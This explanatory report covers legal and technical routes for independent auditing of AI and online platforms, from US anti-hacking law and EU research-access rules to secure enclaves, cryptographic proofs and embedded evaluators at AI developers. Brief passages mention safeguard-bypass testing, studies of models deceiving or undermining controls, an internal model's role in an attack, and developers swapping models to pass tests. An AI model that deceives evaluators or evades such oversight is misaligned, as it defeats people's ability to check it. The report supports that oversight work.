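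The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. In June 2021 the Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the information was not off-limits to him. It described the test as whether the "gates" to a part of a computer system are up or down. By this reasoning, an auditor does not break the CFAA merely by using an ordinary account for a purpose the company dislikes. However, the Court did not decide whether contract terms can count as gates or only technical barriers can.

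In 2022 a federal appeals court in California applied this test in a case between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that scraped data from LinkedIn profiles. The court held that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA, because there is no gate to pass. But the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

This reasoning protects auditors who collect public web pages better than those who test chatbots, because a chatbot usually requires a login. An auditor who opens a new account after a ban has even less protection. In 2016 the same appeals court ruled that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had consented.

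Two rulings from 2024 limited platforms' use of contract claims against scraping. In January a judge held that Meta's terms did not prevent the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. In March another judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for its research on hate speech. He concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed.

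Criminal prosecution has become less likely. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and added that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites was not enough on its own to justify charges. But the department can change this policy, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing. Companies can also try to discredit a test by calling it hacking. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims, alleging among other things that the newspaper had hacked its products to get the evidence. OpenAI did not sue under the CFAA.

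### The ban on breaking digital locks

A second US law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as encryption. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have an exemption, and a 2023 petition sought another for research into bias in generative AI. The proposal later expanded to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly.

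The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI researchers in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, accepted that trustworthy AI was important but said the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. NTIA, which the office must consult, had supported the exemption.

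The refusal was only a partial defeat. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office also clarified that common AI research techniques do not in themselves violate Section 1201. An exemption also would not have stopped a company from banning a tester's account. But if a test involves breaking a digital lock, the researcher has to rely on the security exemption, which may not cover a test for bias.

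The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Copyright Office plans to renew every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which needs a full review. The Office has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and will take comments until March 2027.

### The safe harbour proposal

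Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to solve the problem themselves by making two promises.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

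Some developers already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition for a safe harbour is that the company does not have this power. Even then, a company's promise can't protect a researcher from prosecution, for example if a test causes an image generator to produce illegal material.

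The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it:

- **Approval before testing.** Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and give them access through the organisation's own API key, a code that identifies who is making a request. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse.
- **Review after a suspension.** The company would explain its decision, allow an appeal, preferably to an independent reviewer, and restore the accounts of researchers who had followed the rules.

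One objection is that criminals could use a safe harbour as cover. Someone trying to get instructions for a weapon from a chatbot could claim to be testing its safeguards, and the company might see the same prompts either way. Longpre and colleagues reply that a court could examine the person's conduct afterwards, and that anyone who had broken the law or the reporting rules would have no protection, whatever they called themselves. They add that the existing terms mainly deter honest researchers, leaving malicious users to find the flaws first.

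This is a good answer on lawsuits, because a false claim of research would not succeed in court. It is weaker on account bans, because a court ruling can't take back dangerous instructions once a user has them, and Longpre and colleagues admit that the main difficulty in protecting accounts is distinguishing researchers from malicious users. Approval before testing handles this better than appeals do, but it makes public access more like selective access, and a company might choose only friendly organisations as partners.

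OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering invited testers up to $15,000 for ways round its safeguards that worked across many topics. Later in 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen still judged that developers' safe harbours might not be enough to stop legal risk from deterring research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. These measures mostly meet the legal half of the proposal, and only for companies that choose to take part.

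### Article 40(12) and the decision against X

The EU has gone further for online platforms. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since 2023, requires very large platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to public data on their sites "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Researchers must use the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. A separate procedure under Article 40(4) covers non-public data. Article 40 doesn't cover AI developers as such, but Harrington and Vermeulen note that it could apply to chatbots built into very large platforms.

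Access to public data can still be valuable, because researchers can study only a small part of it without automated collection. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. Of this, €40 million was for failing to give researchers access to public data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive. The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when a US congressional committee published the decision it had obtained by subpoena.

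Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe what the Commission found. For five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined procedure for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. X told the Commission that three employees worked on the applications part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply to researchers, while requiring them to reply within two weeks. The Commission also rejected the main ways in which X had limited access:

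| What X did | What the Commission decided |
|---|---|
| Treated affiliation with an institution as a condition | A platform can't refuse researchers solely because they lack an affiliation |
| Rejected researchers outside the EU, citing data protection | Researchers can live anywhere, provided the research concerns risks in the EU; X must make sure that data transfers are lawful |
| Required studies to be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU, and about X's design rather than its users' behaviour | Studies can examine users and content, and can include other countries where this helps to explain risks in the EU |
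| Steered rejected applicants towards paid access, at $5,000 a month or more for equivalent data | Charging researchers unlawfully restricts their access |
| Banned scraping in its terms | A platform can't ban qualifying researchers from scraping public data |

The decision on scraping is the most useful of these for auditors, because the Commission also concluded that researchers don't need the platform's permission. Asking for it could cause the undue delay that the law prohibits. X can still detect and block scrapers, and blocked researchers then have to prove that they qualify. Marsh and Seiling add that it remains unclear where researchers can challenge a platform's refusal.

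X has since agreed to change its rules under a plan that the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026. X will screen applications faster, provide the data free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping public data (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit of the changes. The board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

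X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, arguing that the Commission had overreached by regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission said it was ready to defend the decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Other platforms may face similar decisions. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok replied that relaxing its safeguards to meet the rule could conflict with EU data protection law, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have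 breached DSA*. Meta made binding commitments on 30 November 2026, but these concern how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions.

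## Access through a trusted intermediary

An auditor who scrapes public pages can find out which videos TikTok shows, but not which ones users reported or what guidelines its moderators followed. The company holds those records and has reason to worry about who sees them. A trusted intermediary can decide whether to grant the auditor's request, hold the data, or run the analysis and release only the results. One body may do several of these jobs, but each requires a different kind of trust.

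| Job | What the auditee must trust the intermediary to do | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on requests | Turn away anyone who would leak or misuse the data | That the intermediary decides fairly and on time, and that the auditee then hands over the right data |
| Holding the data | Keep the data secure and use them only as agreed | That the data are accurate and complete |
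| Running the analysis | Run only approved code and release only approved results | That the code ran unaltered, on the real data or the real model |

The people whom the data describe have to trust the intermediary too, and they rarely have a say in who it is.

### Deciding: a request for TikTok's data

Under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, researchers studying systemic risks can ask for non-public data such as records of what individual users saw, the results of experiments on new features, or logs of changes to moderation systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the procedure that the national coordinators follow.

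Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wrote for DSA Observatory about their attempt to get data from TikTok. They and a colleague, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on the platform because it seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the posts they asked for were public but hard to collect through TikTok's research interface. They also asked for non-public material, including user-reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

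The team applied to the Dutch coordinator, as researchers may do in their own country. But TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, made the decision under Irish law, and the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. Coimisiún na Meán refused the application after about 80 working days. One reason was merely that the researchers' proof of their full-time university jobs was not in an official language of the Irish authority. Others were more substantial, such as too little justification for the data requested and the period they covered. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had prepared for a legal procedure as if it were a grant application. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers and data security staff from the start.

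If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the form of access, and its start and end dates. TikTok could then have asked for changes on the grounds that it did not have the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify stricter safeguards but not automatic refusal. According to the law firm Matheson, a platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal separately under Irish broadcasting law.

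| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to issue a reasoned request | Coordinator in the platform's country | 80 working days, or longer if the coordinator gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Rule on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
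| Finish mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days at most |
| Provide the data | Platform | The date set in the request |
| Report that access has begun | Platform | 3 working days |

Article 40 sets the two 15-day limits, and the delegated act sets the others. If a platform objects at every stage and the coordinator agrees to mediate, the limits add up to more than seven months before the platform has to provide anything, even without extensions or a court case.

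The rules for delivery favour researchers more. The platform must supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. It can't ban standard analytical tools or add its own conditions on handling personal data, unless the reasoned request includes them.

### Forty-nine applications and a single gatekeeper

Demand looked high before the procedure opened. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 103 researchers planned to make 602 applications within a year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, coordinators had received 49, about 8% of that number. Some of the shortfall was predictable, because survey answers didn't commit researchers to applying. But the work of applying has probably deterred others, particularly as a study comparing several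 platforms needs a separate application for each one.

Four months later, the coordinators had still approved no applications. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) attributes this to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS. Weller also reported that coordinators question applicants over several rounds before they consider approval. The European Commission did not say how many of the 49 applications the coordinators had refused and how many were still under review.

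Researchers have to precisely describe data they have never seen, which Del Campo, a law professor in Buenos Aires, lists among the main weaknesses of Article 40. They may miss the records that matter if their request is too narrow, but a broad request may fail the test of necessity. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but the delegated act doesn't require the catalogues to be complete, and Weller described the available ones as superficial.

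At the time of the survey, Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services. Having one authority decide makes rulings more consistent, but a strict reading of the rules or a staff shortage in Dublin would delay research on most of the large platforms at once. Researchers who disagree with a refusal can't take the same request to another coordinator.

A regulator that deals mostly with the same few companies may also come to share their views. The mediation rules leave some room for this, since the platform pays all the costs and helps choose the mediator, and the researcher takes part only if the coordinator invites them. But the coordinator can decline mediation or reject a settlement. The one refusal that researchers have described in detail doesn't suggest favouritism, as Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that their application was inadequate.

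The procedure will soon cover ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI system that the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then request data such as how ChatGPT selects sources when users ask about an election, though OpenAI may dispute how much of the product counts as a search engine.

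### Holding: demographic data that the auditee lacks

An auditor who has every score a hiring tool has produced may still be unable to test the tool for ethnic bias, because the employer never asked applicants about their ethnic origin. Employers may avoid asking because applicants may suspect that the answer will count against them, and because data protection law restricts collecting such data. In *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017), Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed that a trusted third party hold this information instead of the employer.

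In such an arrangement, applicants give the third party their ethnic origin, sex or other characteristics under a reference number. The employer sends the third party each applicant's number and score. The third party matches the two sets of records, calculates the pass rate for each group and returns only those rates. Veale and Binns also suggested that the third party could help the employer build a fairer model without revealing anyone's characteristics.

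If the third party asks about sex only after the decisions, uneven response rates can distort the results. Take the tool that passed 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men. If everyone answers except half of the 800 rejected women, the women's pass rate will look like 200 out of 600, or 0.33, which is higher than the men's 0.30. Asking when people apply avoids this problem and gives the third party its own list of applicants, so it can notice if the employer leaves some of them out.

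The holder also has to limit what the employer can ask. If the employer asks how many of 50 applicants are disabled, then asks the same about the group minus one person, the difference between the answers reveals whether that person is disabled. Holders therefore refuse questions about small or overlapping groups, or add random noise to the answers.

Applicants may not want any single organisation to hold such a list. A technique called secret sharing divides each answer among several holders. Let aᵢ be 1 if applicant i is a woman and 0 if not. The applicant's device splits aᵢ into three random-looking numbers that add up to aᵢ, ignoring multiples of 10,000. For a woman they might be 2,718, 4,906 and 2,377, which add up to 10,001. Each holder gets one number per applicant, and one number by itself reveals nothing. The employer then tells the holders who passed. Each holder adds up its numbers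 for those applicants, and the three totals together give

Σ dᵢaᵢ,

where dᵢ is 1 if applicant i passed and 0 if not. This is the number of women who passed, 200 in the example. No one learns any applicant's sex from the shares unless all three holders combine them.

Meta announced a similar scheme for Instagram in July 2022. The polling company YouGov would ask some US users about their race and ethnicity, and several institutions, including Northeastern University and Texas Southern University, would each store part of the encrypted answers.

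National statistics offices already hold data of this kind, and one of them has supported a third-party audit. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used an algorithm to help choose which students to check for fraud in claiming the higher grant for living away from home. The algorithm scored students on their age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. It did not use their ethnic origin, which the agency did not record. Statistics Netherlands had this data and supplied totals for whole groups to the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, so the auditors did not need to know any individual student's origin. The audit covered more than 250,000 students, and the totals showed that the agency had disproportionately selected those with a non-European migration background.

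### Secure research rooms

Statistics offices also let outside researchers work with individual records in secure rooms. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data without copying them, describes the US version in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. The researcher first obtains "special sworn status", then enters the building without any electronic devices and works at a secure computer. After the researcher leaves, a member of staff reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the output if it is safe to release.

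Researchers in such a room can examine the records behind an odd pattern and change their plan, whereas the third party proposed by Veale and Binns would answer only the questions put to it. However, more people see sensitive records this way, so the office has to trust each researcher. US law reinforces that trust with a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone with sworn status who discloses confidential data.

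Auditors can usually trust the data in these rooms because the statistics office collected them and has no stake in the findings. This reasoning doesn't apply when the auditee supplies the data.

The delegated act adopts the idea of the secure room for platform data. A coordinator can require researchers to work in a "secure processing environment", where the operator must give them enough computing power and restrict them to the data in the request. The operator can be an independent body or the platform itself. An independent operator would be safer for auditors, because the operator must keep logs that identify each user, and a platform that ran its own environment could use them to follow what researchers were looking into before they published.

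### Running: sending the code to the data

An intermediary can run tests for auditors, so that they don't need access to the data themselves. NIST's tests of face-recognition products work this way. Vendors send working copies of their software without the source code, and NIST runs them on photographs that the vendors never see. For a 2019 report, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms were between 10 and 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white.

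NIST therefore measured a serious disparity across most of an industry without exposing anyone's trade secrets. But it could test only what vendors chose to submit. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, did not take part, and the software a vendor submits may not be the version its customers use.

OpenMined's protocol is meant for a wider range of questions. The auditee keeps the data on its own server, and the auditor sends code to them. The nonprofit demonstrates it with a log of prompts given to GPT-2, an early language model, and the model's responses:

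1. The auditee chooses one of five versions of the system, depending on its budget, the questions the auditor wants to ask and how far the two sides trust each other.
2. It sets up a server using OpenMined's software, PySyft.
3. It loads the real log and a mock version with the same columns and size but invented contents.
4. The auditor opens an account, studies the mock log and writes code that works on it. In the example, the code measures how toxic the model's responses are. The auditor then asks permission to run it on the real log.
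5. The auditee reads the code, tries it on the mock log, and accepts or refuses.
6. The two sides discuss any changes, and the auditor can revise the request.
7. The auditor downloads the result.

The auditee releases only the answers to questions it has approved, and the auditor never sees the real log. This arrangement lets auditors ask more varied questions than a fixed interface would, without having to travel.

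But the fifth step has a serious weakness. In OpenMined's example, the auditee runs the code on the real log and sees the result before deciding whether to release it. An auditee could approve flattering results and raise technical objections to the rest. The auditor would at least know that the auditee had refused, but not what the result was. Having an independent body review the code without seeing the result would prevent this, as would requiring the auditee to approve or refuse before the code runs.

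Exploring the data is also slow, because each approval in the example covers a single use. An auditor who notices something strange in a result has to submit new code and wait. Auditors can't use mock data to work out which questions to ask, since its contents are invented. This could matter a lot in an investigation like METR's of the OpenAI agents, where investigators corrected their reading of the word "PHASEONE" only by reading more transcripts, which they probably couldn't have planned in advance.

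OpenMined has tried the software with companies. In 2022 it announced a project with Twitter to let outsiders reproduce the platform's research on how its algorithm amplified political posts. That November, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed most of the team responsible for such work. A later trial went further, with outside researchers using PySyft to study data from recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The trial was part of the Christchurch Call, a campaign against terrorist content online that governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 attacks on mosques in New Zealand. It was evidence that remote analysis can work on commercial systems, but the companies had volunteered, and the trial was designed more to test the method than to find out whether the recommendations did harm.

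### Secure hardware

OpenMined acknowledges that in the simplest version of its system, the auditor has to trust that the auditee has loaded the real data. The more advanced versions add checks, some of which depend on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the computer's owner.

The manufacturer builds into the chip a secret key that nobody else knows. Anyone can use a matching public key to encrypt data that only this chip can read. The chip also calculates a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash with a secret key. The hash is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the software. Before sending any data, each party compares the signed hash with the hash of the program it has agreed to.

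For the hiring tool, the vendor could load the program that scores interviews into the enclave, a third party could load data on applicants' ethnic origins, and the auditor could load the code that calculates the gap in scores between ethnic groups. Only the size of that gap would leave the enclave. OpenMined argues that this is most useful when there is no organisation that everyone would trust. For example, a bank and a hospital would struggle to find an organisation that understood both industries but had no interests in either.

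Auditors of general-purpose models can also use enclaves to keep their test questions hidden from the developer. OpenMined tried this with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in 2024, in a setup where neither side had to reveal its material to the other. They used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and a secret test. The following year, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave and produced a signed record of which tests it had run on which model. Both projects showed that the technique works, but neither audited a secret model.

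An auditor who relies on an enclave has to trust the chipmaker instead of the auditee, and someone who can open the computer can defeat the enclave more easily. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the signals passing between a processor and its memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys used to sign the hashes. Someone with such a key could fake a signed record. Chipmakers generally don't promise to protect against physical attacks, but in an audit the computer's owner may have a reason to cheat. Putting the machine in an independent data centre would help, although the auditor would again be relying on a trusted organisation.

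### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An auditor could use such proofs to check which model produced an answer, without relying on special hardware.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model,

c = H(w, r),

where w stands for the model's weights, r is a random number and H is a hash function. The value c doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later find different weights that give the same c. The auditor sends an input x. The developer returns an output y, together with a proof that it knows some w and r for which both c = H(w, r) and y = f(w, x), where f is the calculation the model performs. The auditor can check the proof without seeing w. If the developer had switched to a better-behaved model for the test, it could not have produced a valid proof.

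These proofs require far more computing than producing the answers does. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a test of 3,000 questions would take one machine about a month. An auditor could save time by asking for proofs of a random sample of answers, chosen after the developer had returned them all. If the developer had used another model for 5% of the answers, a sample of 100 would include at least one of those answers more than 99% of the time.

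A proof also covers only the model the developer has committed to. Customers might be using a different model unless they too receive proofs tied to the same c. The proof also doesn't cover filters or other software around the model that the developer has left out of f.

Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended the method to training data in 2024 with a system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to a dataset as well as to the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask, for instance, whether a copyrighted image is in the dataset and get a provably correct answer. They demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than the leading language models.

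### When the data are wrong

In April 2018 Facebook agreed to share data on its users' behaviour with academics through Social Science One, an independent body led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Foundations paid for the research, and Facebook had no right to approve the findings before publication. Social Science One could choose the researchers, but it depended on Facebook to prepare the data. The main dataset covered tens of millions of web links that people had shared, and disagreements over privacy delayed its release until February 2020.

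In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset's figures didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed posts. Facebook then admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, those who had not engaged with enough political pages for the company to estimate their political leanings. It apologised and described this as a technical error. By then researchers had worked with the data for more than a year, and anyone using them to study political polarisation in the US had seen only the more politically engaged users.

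Data supplied under Article 40(4) could also be incomplete. The delegated act requires the platform to report that it has given access, but sets out no procedure for the coordinator to check that the data are complete. The Commission can act against a platform that withholds data, but only after someone notices. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs would not have caught Facebook's error either, because they can show that code ran correctly on a file, but not that the file includes everyone it should. Giglietto found the error by comparing the data with a second source. Auditors can sometimes create such a source by asking volunteers to donate their own records.

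## Restricted access by agreement with the developer

Volunteers can donate what appeared on their own screens, but not a company's source code, training records or internal discussions. An auditor without legal powers needs the company's agreement to see those, and the company then has a say in what the auditor looks at, whom they talk to and what they publish.

### An early contract: the pymetrics audit

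The start-up pymetrics screened job applicants with twelve games. When an employer wanted to fill a role, people who already did that job well played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played similarly. The company claimed that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, which requires the group with the lowest pass rate to pass at least 80% as often as the group with the highest. In the summer of 2020, it let researchers from Northeastern University check this claim.

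*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the terms of one such agreement. Pymetrics gave the researchers its source code, documentation and representative datasets. It paid through a grant to the university, entirely in advance, so the money did not depend on the findings. The researchers could publish any results, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented them from publishing the company's code, documents and data. They did not tell pymetrics beforehand which methods they would use or exactly what they would investigate. They also published the contract, the non-disclosure agreement and the budget.

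Access to the code let the researchers run tests that an outsider could not. They built datasets designed to trick the software into approving a biased model, but none worked, because every path through the code led to the bias test. They confirmed that the software did not use demographic data to train its models, and that two data scientists had to complete a checklist before releasing a model. They found that the way the software filled gaps in players' records affected some demographic groups more than others, but not enough to undermine the bias test. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

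The researchers did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, or whether the models were fair by any other definition. They considered only the seven groups that the US employment regulator uses for such tests, two by sex and five by race or ethnicity. Pymetrics compared the sexes with each other and the ethnic groups with each other, which can hide disparities between combinations of sex and ethnicity. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and the tool passes 30%, 50%, 50% and 30% of them. Men and women then both pass at a rate of 40%, as do white and Black applicants, so the tool meets the rule on both counts even though Black women pass only 60% as often as white women.

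The researchers also checked only the tests that pymetrics ran before releasing a model. Pymetrics ran these tests on a set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had volunteered their demographic details. If an employer's real applicants differed from these players, a model could pass the test and still break the four-fifths rule in use. Pymetrics said it also monitored real applicants' results, but the audit did not cover this monitoring.

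At pymetrics' request, the researchers removed the section of their report that explained how the company trained its models. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published a version without the trade secrets as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that the company's staff did not write or change the audit's methods or results. Readers can learn what type of model pymetrics used and how it prepared the data, but they have to trust the researchers that the code matched the description.

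Wilson and his colleagues called this a "cooperative audit" and hoped other companies would copy it. It worked well for a small system and a precise claim. General-purpose models are much harder to audit this way because developers make many claims about them, change them constantly and guard the details more closely.

### The pledges of September 2026

Before 2026, developers of the most capable models mostly invited outsiders to run short tests before a release or to review a document. In an October 2025 pilot, for example, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees.

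The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to calls for much more access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which these evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. In an open letter six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum also cited statements by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft in favour of embedding outside organisations.

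Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker promise than employee-like access, since a company can work with an auditor and show them very little. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible but noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

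### What the agreements allow

Anthropic's agreement covers six METR staff, who have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that, according to the company's announcement, METR has about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic, and the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

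OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, each with its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have provisionally agreed on a second project to test OpenAI's monitoring.
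- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internals of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs.

Unlike the others', Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If third-party auditors are defined by whose behalf they act on, Goodfire is at best a borderline case.

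Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of OpenAI's agreements. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those METR has at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Internal tools, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the project |
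| Duration | Ongoing | Transluce has six weeks, Apollo Research four months |
| Approval of staff | Anthropic expects expertise and independence, including no shares in the company | OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Payment | None | None to METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Choice of questions | METR makes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Agreed for each project; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
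| Redaction | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | Transluce and Apollo Research may have to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions |
| Results on unreleased models | Anthropic can't veto publication, but the redaction categories apply | Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What staff tell them | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing it |
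| Appeal | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to a board committee |

The redaction terms differ more than the table shows. Anthropic's categories include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, which gives Apollo some protection against abuse of redactions. Transluce and Apollo can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

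Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious restriction. It will test at least one such model, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was internal, so Transluce could find a similar problem and be unable to publish it. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. But the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing, and nobody outside will be able to tell whether it responded well.

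### Where OpenAI falls short of Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The largest gap is in whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees on a pre-approved list, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

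Von Arx also said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees often form their view of a project from such channels, because formal documents record the decision but leave out who disagreed and why. The assessors also see only a selection of the material. Transluce, for instance, will review some of OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of its models. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report which requests the company refused.

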